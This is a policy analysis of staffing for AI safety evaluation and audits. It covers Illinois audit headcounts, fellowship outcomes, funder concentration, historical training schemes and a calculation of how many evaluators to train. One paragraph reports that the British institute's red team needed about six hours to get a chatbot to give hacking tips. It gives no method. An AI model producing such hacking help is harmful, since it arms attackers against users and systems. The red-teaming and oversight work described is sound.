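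The EU's AI Act also creates work for the regulator. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and impose sanctions on their developers, and since August 2026 companies have had to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to their models. The Commission's AI Office needs staff who can decide what to ask for and judge the answers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), becoming the first US state to require independent safety audits of advanced AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and that breaking the law carries a penalty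 of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework and the Act's requirements for that framework. Their work is closer to a compliance audit than to a new test of the model. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework has to cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models.

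### How many auditors does Illinois need?

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Let N be the number of developers covered, T the number of auditors on each team, M the months that an audit takes, and U the months a year that an auditor spends on audits, with the rest going on holidays, training and finding clients. Then

full-time auditors needed = N × T × M ÷ U

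With U set at eight months:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (N) | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Auditors on each team (T) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Months per audit (M) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Full-time auditors needed | 11 | 50 | 225 |

The low case covers only the largest American developers. The high case adds smaller American companies and some foreign ones, and allows for auditors who rerun some of the developer's tests.

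Perhaps half of each team would be lawyers, security specialists and ordinary auditors. The middle case would then need about 25 AI specialists (4 per cent of the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025) and the high case about 110 (nearly a fifth). These are averages, and demand would vary over the year. If all ten developers in the middle case wanted their audits in the same four months, they would need 100 auditors at once, and many of those auditors would have to find other work for the rest of the year.

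Other states may copy Illinois, but one audit could satisfy several states if their rules are similar. Requiring independent tests of the models each year would add much more work.

New students will not be trained in time to do the first audits. Someone who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate after the audits of 2028, 2029 and 2030. Most of the people who could do the first audits already work in AI, and many work for or own shares in the companies that need auditing, so even 25 independent specialists may be hard to find.

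### Do people who train for AI safety find jobs?

Fellowships are the quickest way into AI safety work for people who already have technical skills. The best known, MATS, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for about three months of research. Shorter courses, such as BlueDot Impact's, introduce beginners to the subject. MATS reports that most of its alumni now work in the field, but it selects fellows from a much larger pool of applicants, and many of those selected would probably have entered the field anyway.

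There are few outcome figures for the other programmes. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis in which 37 per cent of BlueDot's 2022 cohort later worked full-time in AI safety, and puts the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people entered the field because of the course. This matters because trainees in the TechHire trial did no better overall than applicants who did not get a place.

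The 37 per cent is also unlikely to hold for much larger classes. If technical jobs in the field grow by 21 per cent a year and other jobs by 30 per cent, the 2025 totals imply about 280 new jobs in the following year, plus replacements for people who leave. If a government put 1,000 people a year through such courses, 370 of them would have to find jobs in the field to match the 2022 rate. They would be competing with fellows, doctoral graduates and experienced engineers.

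Doctorates give deeper training in research, but they take at least five years, and the particular tests and tools a student learns at the start will be out of date by the end. They make more sense for teaching experimental design and statistics than for filling a vacancy.

Secondments and short government jobs move trained people to where they are needed, but they don't add to the total supply. Staff at the British institute have come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". IFP suggests that the American centre could borrow people from other agencies and outside institutions, though it thinks this would not be enough to run even a limited centre.

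Short stays do help newcomers by creating more openings. An institute with 100 technical staff who each stay about three years has roughly 33 openings a year, even when its budget is flat. A laboratory with 100 permanent researchers, of whom three leave each year, has only three. A flat budget would therefore shut out fewer new evaluators than it did new physicists, provided that the institute is still allowed to replace people who leave.

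### Dependence on a few funders

Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. Much of it comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In a count of acknowledgements in safety papers, Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers and the next largest charitable funder in 10. It has paid for fellowships and for organisations that hire the fellows, as the American defence budget did in physics.

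The field has already lost one large funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable Future Fund, which had promised money to AI safety projects among others, closed at once. Some grantees were left without money they had planned to spend on staff.

Suppose one foundation pays for 300 posts and 10 per cent of the people in them leave each year. With a steady budget, there are 30 openings a year. If the foundation cuts its grants by a fifth, 60 posts disappear, so there are no openings and 30 people lose their jobs. By then, the next class of fellows has probably been selected.

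Public money could reduce this dependence, but it is concentrated too. The British institute's £60 million is about two-thirds of the estimate for worldwide philanthropic spending in 2024, so one decision in London matters nearly as much as the choices of all foundations together. The British plan went from a small cut to a large increase in a single year. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds researchers outside government. New partners had brought that fund to £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.

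Companies supply much of the rest, both as employers and in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to the biosecurity laboratory that HM Treasury announced in October 2026. The Illinois audits will also depend on company money, since each developer has to hire its own auditor. Demand for audits should be steadier than grant funding as long as the law stands, but it comes from perhaps ten customers, so an auditor could lose about a tenth of the market by losing one client.

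### Would more entrants help?

Some people in the field doubt that it needs more beginners. They think the real limits are the number of senior people who can supervise research, access to the models, and the authority to act on what evaluators find.

The supply of experienced supervisors limits how many newcomers the field can train. If 150 of the 600 technical researchers are experienced enough to train others, and each can take two newcomers a year without neglecting their own work, the field can absorb 300 a year however many apply. Longterm Wiki reports a complaint that the training programmes focus too much on researchers. The British institute's search for a programme manager, who plans research and removes obstacles but need not be a machine learning researcher, suggests that other skills are scarce too.

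Hiring a beginner also doesn't make up for losing an experienced person. By November 2026 the British institute's website described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in May, became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

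The argument about supervision is weaker than it looks, because people become senior quickly in such a young field. Xander Davies was 25 in May 2026 and led the British institute's red team, which tries to break through models' safeguards. His team had recently needed only about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Physics in the 1960s could rarely have produced a head of research that young. A shortage of mentors in AI safety may therefore ease within a few years if the people trained now stay.

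Government testers depend on companies for access to their models. The British institute has no power to regulate, and its researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that the company allowed to test it. The American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the release, according to IFP. More staff would not have given that agency access. But good staff may have helped the British institute, which published its results six days after the announcement. Companies have reason to trust it with information about flaws in their models.

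The American centre is the strongest case for the sceptics. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, and by November it had published none for months. Twice as many evaluators would not have made any results public. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre would test, was among those asking for more money for it.

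The European Union is closer to the reverse case. Its AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, and the units that would use that power have 71 people, so a few dozen qualified recruits could make a real difference. The contracts on offer still last six years at most.

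## Which ways of paying for expertise fit AI evaluation, oversight and safety?

The EU's AI Office could use a few dozen more experts now, and Illinois will need auditors from 2028, but nobody knows how many such specialists governments and companies will want in 2035. A government can pay for training, jobs or both, and can commit for a few months or for decades. Some earlier programmes trained people quickly, or in large numbers, without creating a glut like the one physicists faced around 1970. These programmes help show which arrangements suit a small field with an uncertain future, though their conditions differed from those in AI safety and one ran into serious trouble in 2025.

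### The wartime courses

In October 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War, Congress gave the Office of Education $9 million for short engineering courses, because defence factories needed engineers sooner than universities could graduate them. Cornell University began the first course, for aircraft companies in Buffalo, on 9 December, two months after President Roosevelt signed the law. The programme later added chemistry, physics and management and became Engineering, Science, and Management War Training. By the time it ended in June 1945, 227 colleges had run about 68,000 courses with close to 1.8 million enrolments.

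Colleges chose the subjects by asking nearby companies. According to the U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training*, each college surveyed local needs with a regional adviser, estimated how many suitable people could take a course, and sent the Office a proposal with a budget. Teaching could begin as soon as the Office approved the proposal and enough students enrolled. Courses lasted from a few weeks to several months, and some met after working hours so that people could keep their jobs. Many covered very specific subjects, such as the courses in motor freight rates, highway engineering and traffic control that the Office of Defense Transportation's *Federal Aids to Training* (1942) recommended to transport companies.

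The government paid for the teaching, and students paid for their textbooks and living costs. About 450,000 people enrolled in the year to June 1942, at a cost of about $20 million, or $44 each (roughly $800 in 2025 money). Nobody guaranteed them a job, but college placement offices and the public employment service helped them look.

Some students already had a long education and took a course to add one new skill. In the summer of 1941 the University of Pennsylvania taught electronics for ten weeks to 30 people, 16 of whom had doctorates. John Mauchly, a student, and J. Presper Eckert, a teaching assistant, went on to build ENIAC, America's first large-scale digital computer. The courses also reached people whom engineering schools had turned away. Women made up less than 1 per cent of the students at first and 22 per cent after the country entered the war. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's committee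 heard about trained women who could not find jobs.

The evidence that the courses worked is indirect, because nobody compared the students with similar people who did not enrol. The chief metallurgist of Republic Steel said that about three-quarters of the company's new professionals had come through them. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Reconciliation of 1940 and 1950 Census Counts of Engineers*, estimated that 320,000 people entered engineering in the 1940s, including 179,000 new engineering graduates and another 103,000 people, mostly without degrees. This last group entered through the war courses, promotion at work, training in the armed forces and company schemes. Even if all 103,000 had taken the courses, they would account for fewer than 6% of enrolments. Most students were probably learning something extra for a job they already had or were about to start, which was largely the programme's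 purpose.

The war made all this easier. The government was buying the aircraft and radar, so demand was secure while the fighting lasted, and colleges had teachers to spare because the draft had emptied their classrooms. In AI safety, by contrast, experienced supervisors are among the scarcest people. Even in wartime, the skills a government wanted could change quickly. In December 1942 the Army began sending soldiers to universities to study engineering, languages and medicine, and 14 months later it drastically cut the program.

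### CyberCorps and the hiring freeze

The CyberCorps scholarships connect training to a job more closely. The US government created them in 2000 to recruit computer security staff. Students receive tuition and a stipend, intern with a public body, and then work for the government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* puts the number of participants since 2000 at 4,000 to 5,000, or at most 200 a year. For most of that time the scheme worked well. The internships let students and agencies assess each other, and students got their security clearances before they graduated. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide, told CyberScoop that finding a post "wasn't really a concern".

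In early 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring. From February, agencies such as NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew offers already made to CyberCorps students, according to Defense One (2025). A graduate who does not find a qualifying post within 18 months has to repay the scholarship, often more than $100,000. By the autumn over 200 students had organised to seek a solution. One official e-mail urged them to "get creative" in their search, and some agencies at a September job fair had no posts to fill. CyberScoop also cites an estimate of 500,000 open cybersecurity jobs in the United States, but almost none of them would meet the scholarship's work obligation, which excludes jobs at banks, for example.

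The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the scholarships with the National Science Foundation (NSF), then planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, CyberScoop reported. Graduates would have more time but would still owe either the work or the money. The office had not yet made anyone repay, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In December the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened 100 internships to the students, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). CISA cancelled them in April 2026 because of a lapse in its department's funding, the newsletter CyberMaterial reported.

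The same freeze affected a similar scholarship at the Defense Department. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators warned that the department was budgeting over $100,000 a year for each scholarship and might lose the graduates to private companies. The department's SMART scholarships go further than CyberCorps by including a civilian job on graduation. Seven engineering students at the University of Central Florida received them in October 2026 (Huston, 2026, *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships*).

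The NSF extended CyberCorps to AI in 2026 and renamed it CyberAICorps. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* describes two kinds of scholarship, one that prepares security specialists to use AI and one that prepares AI specialists to protect AI systems. Students in the second kind must take at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity, and their training is close to some of the work of an AI evaluator. NSF made the first awards to 14 universities, each worth up to $2.5 million over three years. If a student's stipend, tuition and fees are assumed to total $70,000 a year, the 14 awards would pay for at most 250 students for two years each.

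The government did not change the part that failed in 2025. Under NSF's *FAQ*, students are responsible for finding their own internships and government jobs, with help from job fairs and newsletters. The law still requires them to repay if they do not complete the service. Stipends are $27,000 for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students.

People are eager to apply when the training is itself a job. In July 2026 the Defense Department advertised a 12-month paid apprenticeship in cybersecurity (KLIF, *12-Month Paid Cyber Apprenticeship Now Open*, 2026). It closed applications early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*, 2026). The department had too few places for the beginners who wanted them.

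### Opening universities in Italy and Finland

Short courses and scholarships target particular jobs. After the Second World War, Italy and Finland instead expanded university education in science and engineering, and economists have since tracked the graduates' inventions.

Until 1960 only students from Italy's academic high schools could study science or engineering at university. In 1961 the government began admitting graduates of industrial high schools too, with a cap until 1965. The share of all high school graduates who started a STEM degree rose from 11.1 per cent in 1960 to 18.6 per cent in 1965. In *Scientific Education and Innovation*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017) matched the school records of 46,473 students in Milan to their later jobs and patents. They compared industrial students before and after the reform with academic students, who could take these degrees both before and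 after it.

Among the best quarter of industrial students, those who took a STEM degree after the reform were 43 to 58 per cent less likely to patent. Weaker students became more likely to patent. Before 1961 the best industrial students had mostly become technicians in manufacturing firms, where people often invent things. With a degree, many became self-employed engineers or civil servants instead. Italy may not have lost much, because the best students were not significantly less likely to get an American patent, which Italian inventors usually sought only for more valuable inventions.

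The published version, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2020), emphasises the gains more. The degrees changed what graduates invented and helped them reach senior positions where they were more involved in innovation. But it also reports that some of the most able graduates used them to enter jobs with little patenting. An AI safety programme carries a similar risk, since anyone who can test an advanced model can probably also get a job building one.

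Finland got a clearer benefit. Students there could once take a university engineering degree only in Helsinki or Turku. Oulu started teaching engineering in 1959, Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969, and the annual intake rose from 600 to 1,800 in under 20 years. *Education and Invention* (Toivanen and Väänänen, 2011) used these openings to separate the effect of the degree from the talent of the people who choose it. Teenagers who grew up near a new university were more likely to become engineers. If living nearby affects invention only through the degree, any extra patents by people from these areas must come from the education.

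By this method, an engineering degree raised the chance of patenting about two and a half times as much as a simple comparison of engineers with other people suggests. Toivanen and Väänänen calculate that Finnish inventors would have had about 20 per cent fewer American patents without the three new universities. These estimates could be wrong if the universities also attracted firms that did research, because people born nearby might then have patented more even without a degree. The article version, Toivanen and Väänänen (2016), also finds a positive effect.

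The benefits took a long time to arrive. The number of engineering students who started between 1951 and 1977 closely tracks the number of patents between 1981 and 2007, but any two steadily rising series will do this. *Parental Education and Invention*, a later study of 1.45 million Finns, finds that a parent's master's degree also raises the children's chance of becoming inventors, a benefit no manpower forecast in 1959 would have counted. In a short summary of their work, Toivanen and Väänänen (2013) caution that the result may not hold outside postwar Finland, where a growing industry could use the engineers.

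### Why these programmes avoided a bust

The physicists of 1971 had started long courses because of a job market that depended on the defence budget, and the budget changed before they finished. Students on the war courses ran little risk of this because they were in class for weeks or months, each course began only after somebody had asked local employers what they needed, and most students could return to their old work if the need disappeared. The short courses also let Congress end the programme after the war without waiting years for the last class to graduate.

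Finland's engineering students needed five years of training before they could work. But engineering is a broad subject and many private firms hired engineers, so no single government decision could close the job market. CyberCorps had only about 200 students a year and a real need for them, which seemed enough for 25 years. But one employer controlled every qualifying job, so a hiring freeze could stop new appointments even when the work still needed doing.

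Specific tests in AI evaluation go out of date within months, as the contents of wartime courses did, but good judgement takes years to develop. Training in current tools therefore needs to be quick to start and stop, while training that takes years needs to be broad. Because a few governments, companies and foundations pay for nearly all the jobs, someone has to secure those jobs before the students arrive.

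### Comparing designs for AI work

The costs in the table are rough. Several rows use the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year for one technical specialist in the US government. The figure of $70,000 a year for a doctoral student or scholarship holder is an assumption. So is the cost of a three-month conversion course, which is $20,000 for teaching plus $50,000 in pay for an engineer who earns $200,000 a year.

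| Design | Rough cost | Time before the person can do the work | If demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral fellowship | $350,000 over five years | Five years or more | Students keep graduating for another five years, though with skills that other employers want |
| Scholarship with a service obligation | $140,000 over two years | Two years | Graduates may owe the money |
| Conversion course for experienced experts | $70,000 | About three months | Courses stop within months, and people go back to their old field |
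| Permanent public post | $350,000 a year | Only the hiring time, if the person has the skills | The state goes on paying, or dismisses staff |
| Secondment | Up to $350,000 a year | Weeks or months, partly for security clearance | People return to their employers |
| Reserve corps | $22,000 a year for each reservist | A conversion course, then yearly practice | The state stops calling people up |
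| Audit fees | About $1.75 million an audit, paid by the developer | Months for experienced auditors | Fees continue while the law stands |
| Multi-year institute budget | $26 million to $84 million a year for the American centre | None of its own | Money continues to the end of the period, then may stop at once |

Conversion courses come closest to the wartime model. A security tester, statistician or virologist already has the part of the skill that takes years to learn, but still needs to know how AI models behave and how tests of them go wrong. Since knowing the subject helped people catch AI's mistakes more than experience with AI agents did, it makes sense to start with subject experts. The number of courses depends on how many experienced evaluators have time to teach.

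Doctoral fellowships take too long to fill current vacancies, but they can train the people who will supervise others in the 2030s. Funding the same modest number of fellowships every year would protect students better than a surge after an alarm. The National Defense Education Act gave preference to future college teachers, and a fellowship for AI safety could favour people who want to teach and supervise. If advanced AI changed the field completely, someone with a doctorate in statistics or computer security would still have a good chance of finding other work.

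A reserve corps would be a list of trained people with other jobs whom a government could call up after a serious incident or before an important test. At the same $350,000 rate, three weeks of paid practice a year would cost about $22,000 a person, so 300 reservists would cost $6.6 million a year, about the same as 19 full-time specialists. Nobody has yet tested this for AI. The weak point is that the tools reservists practise with would change from one yearly exercise to the next. Many reservists would also work for AI companies, which would rule them out of some investigations.

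Secondments have the same conflict of interest, but the people on them learn how government works and can return later. Two American schemes similarly bring technical people into government. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, told the graduates, "This government has starved for talent." The newer US Tech Force places AI and engineering staff across agencies, and the USAJOBS listing *Mission Engineer* advertised many vacancies in Washington in December 2026.

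Audit fees could support a profession that depends less on government budgets. If Illinois needs 50 full-time auditors for ten audits a year, each audit takes five auditor-years, or about $1.75 million. That is 0.35 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois law starts to apply. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can favor a lenient one. A state could avoid this by charging each developer a fixed fee and choosing the auditor itself.

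Institute budgets matter most, because none of these designs does much good without lasting posts. A three-year commitment of $52 million a year would let the American centre employ about 150 specialists on contracts of a sensible length. If staff stay about three years, about a third of the posts would fall vacant each year, so the centre could also shrink without many dismissals.

Britain and the EU make longer funding commitments than the United States. Britain has set its institute's budget several years ahead, and the EU's AI Office offers contracts of up to six years. A government can still break a multi-year promise, but it has to do so openly, whereas a yearly budget can lapse if nobody acts.

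### How many people to train

A government that has secured the money for posts still has to decide how many people to train for them. It doesn't know how many it will need, and training too many may be much worse than training too few, or the reverse. A standard inventory calculation, which shops use to decide how much perishable stock to order, fits this problem well.

Let Cu be the cost of having one person too few. For an evaluator, this might include a delayed test, a higher salary to attract someone from elsewhere, and some chance of missing a dangerous fault. Let Co be the cost of having one person too many, such as the wasted tuition and the years the trainee could have spent on something else. Suppose the government plans to train Q people and considers adding one more. If the need turns out to be greater than Q, the extra person saves Cu. Otherwise the extra person wastes Co. The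 extra place is worth funding as long as

Cu × (chance that need is greater than Q) > Co × (chance that need is Q or less)

The two sides balance, and the government should stop, when

chance that need is Q or less = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

Suppose the need is equally likely to be any number from 1,000 to 5,000 people. If a missing evaluator costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the government should train enough people to have a 9/(9 + 1), or 9/10, chance of meeting the need. That is 1,000 + 0.9 × 4,000, or 4,600 people. If the two costs are equal, it should train 3,000, the middle of the range.

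Now add a 30 per cent chance that AI takes over the work and nobody needs these people. The chance that need is Q or less is then 0.3 before the government has trained anyone, and the range from 1,000 to 5,000 covers only the remaining 0.7. The number to train becomes

1,000 + 4,000 × (target chance − 0.3) ÷ 0.7

The best number to train is about 4,430 if a missing evaluator costs nine times as much as a surplus one, and about 2,140 if they cost the same. The possibility of automation barely changes the first number but cuts the second by more than a quarter. If a missing evaluator costs less than about 43 per cent as much as a surplus one, the best number to train is zero.

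| | No automation | 30 per cent chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing person costs nine times as much | 4,600 | 4,430 |
| Equal costs | 3,000 | 2,140 |

The cost ratio depends on the kind of training. If a missing evaluator costs $630,000 and a wasted conversion course costs $70,000, the ratio is 9 to 1. For a wasted doctorate at $350,000, it is 1.8 to 1, and with the same chance of automation the number of people to train drops from 4,430 to about 2,960. These figures don't account for need being harder to predict over five years than over three months. A government can therefore overshoot much more with short courses than with long ones.

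The range of 1,000 to 5,000 is an assumption and may well be too high, since the best-known count found only about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. The calculation also works only if "need" means posts that somebody will fund. If a country pays for 1,500 evaluators, anyone it trains beyond that number is surplus, even if its social goal is 4,000.

A government can also set the number in stages. It could train 1,000 people through short courses in the first year, see how many find work in the field and how much AI can do, and then decide how many to train next. The wartime Office of Education did something like this when it approved courses one at a time. The approach works badly for doctorates because the state would admit four more classes before seeing the results of the first.

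### Who pays when the number is wrong

On the assumptions above, training 4,430 people would leave an average of about 2,360, more than half, without a post. In the 30 per cent of cases where AI takes over the work, none of them would get a post. This may be a sensible gamble for a country, but each trainee would have a slightly less than even chance of doing the work.

The state can easily undercount the cost of training too many people. Under the CyberCorps rules, a graduate who finds no government post repays the money. If the state counts only its own losses, Co is almost zero, Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) is close to 1, and the best number to train appears to be nearly 5,000. The cost of the surplus then falls on people in their twenties with six-figure debts. A university that gets grants and cheap research staff from doctoral students has a similar reason to admit too many.

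A hiring freeze affects every scholar at once, and students cannot prevent it or prepare for it. The government causes the risk and has far more money to absorb it, so there is a strong case that it should bear the cost. CyberCorps students suggested to CyberScoop that the government waive repayment for people who could not find a post, or offer a scholarship only if a job exists at the end. Waiving $100,000 each for 200 graduates would cost $20 million, as much as eight of the largest CyberAICorps awards.

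A general waiver of the debt would tempt some graduates to avoid government work and take a better-paid job elsewhere. The state could prevent most of this by cancelling the debt only for people who had applied for suitable posts and had not refused an offer. A rule that requires a job for each scholarship is harder to keep, since many of the students whom agencies dropped in 2025 already had offers. Each scholarship would need a reserved post in the budget, which a new administration could still cut, so a sensible contract would include the waiver as well.

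Breaking such promises also makes future recruitment harder. Several CyberCorps students said they would not have signed up if they had known what would happen, and one called the experience "walking into a trap". If able students stay away from the new AI scholarships, the government will have to pay more to get the same people.

### Urgency, automation and the wrong recruits

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may think careful planning is not essential. They would say that being one evaluator short could do a hundred times as much harm as having one too many. At that ratio, the calculation gives about 4,960 people, almost the top of the range. If they are right about the danger, training too many people would do little harm by comparison.

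But urgency also affects the choice of training. A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032 or later, which is too late for a danger in 2029. Emergency money should go first to posts, computing and conversion courses, and to the experienced people who can teach them. Planning did not slow the Americans down much in 1940 either. They asked employers about their needs before each course and still had a class running two months after the law passed.

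The opposite objection is that AI will soon do the testing and overseeing itself. This has some force, because AI agents can already do much of the routine work. But AI might do only half the work, reducing the need to between 500 and 2,500 people. At the 9 to 1 ratio, a government that knew this would train 2,300 people, far fewer than the 4,430 it should train with a 30 per cent chance of full automation. A sensible plan therefore has to allow for partial automation, which may be more likely than full automation. AI could also increase the need by producing much more work for people to check. Governments can limit the waste by training people in skills that are useful elsewhere, such as statistics and computer security, which lowers Co whatever happens.

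Generous funding could also attract people who want money or status and do not care about safety. Some CyberCorps students joined mainly because it paid for their education and had not considered government work before, though the program was partly meant to recruit people the government would not otherwise have reached. In Finland, students who took engineering only because a university had opened nearby seem to have been more inventive than the typical engineer. But distance had kept those students out, and people who come for a high salary may be different.

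The Italian graduates are the better warning for AI safety. The reform attracted able people, but many of the ablest chose other careers because their degrees allowed them to. Neither selecting applicants for sincerity nor lowering the stipend would have prevented this. A service obligation keeps people for a few years, if the state keeps its commitments. After that, they will stay only if the work is interesting, the pay is tolerable and someone acts on what they find.
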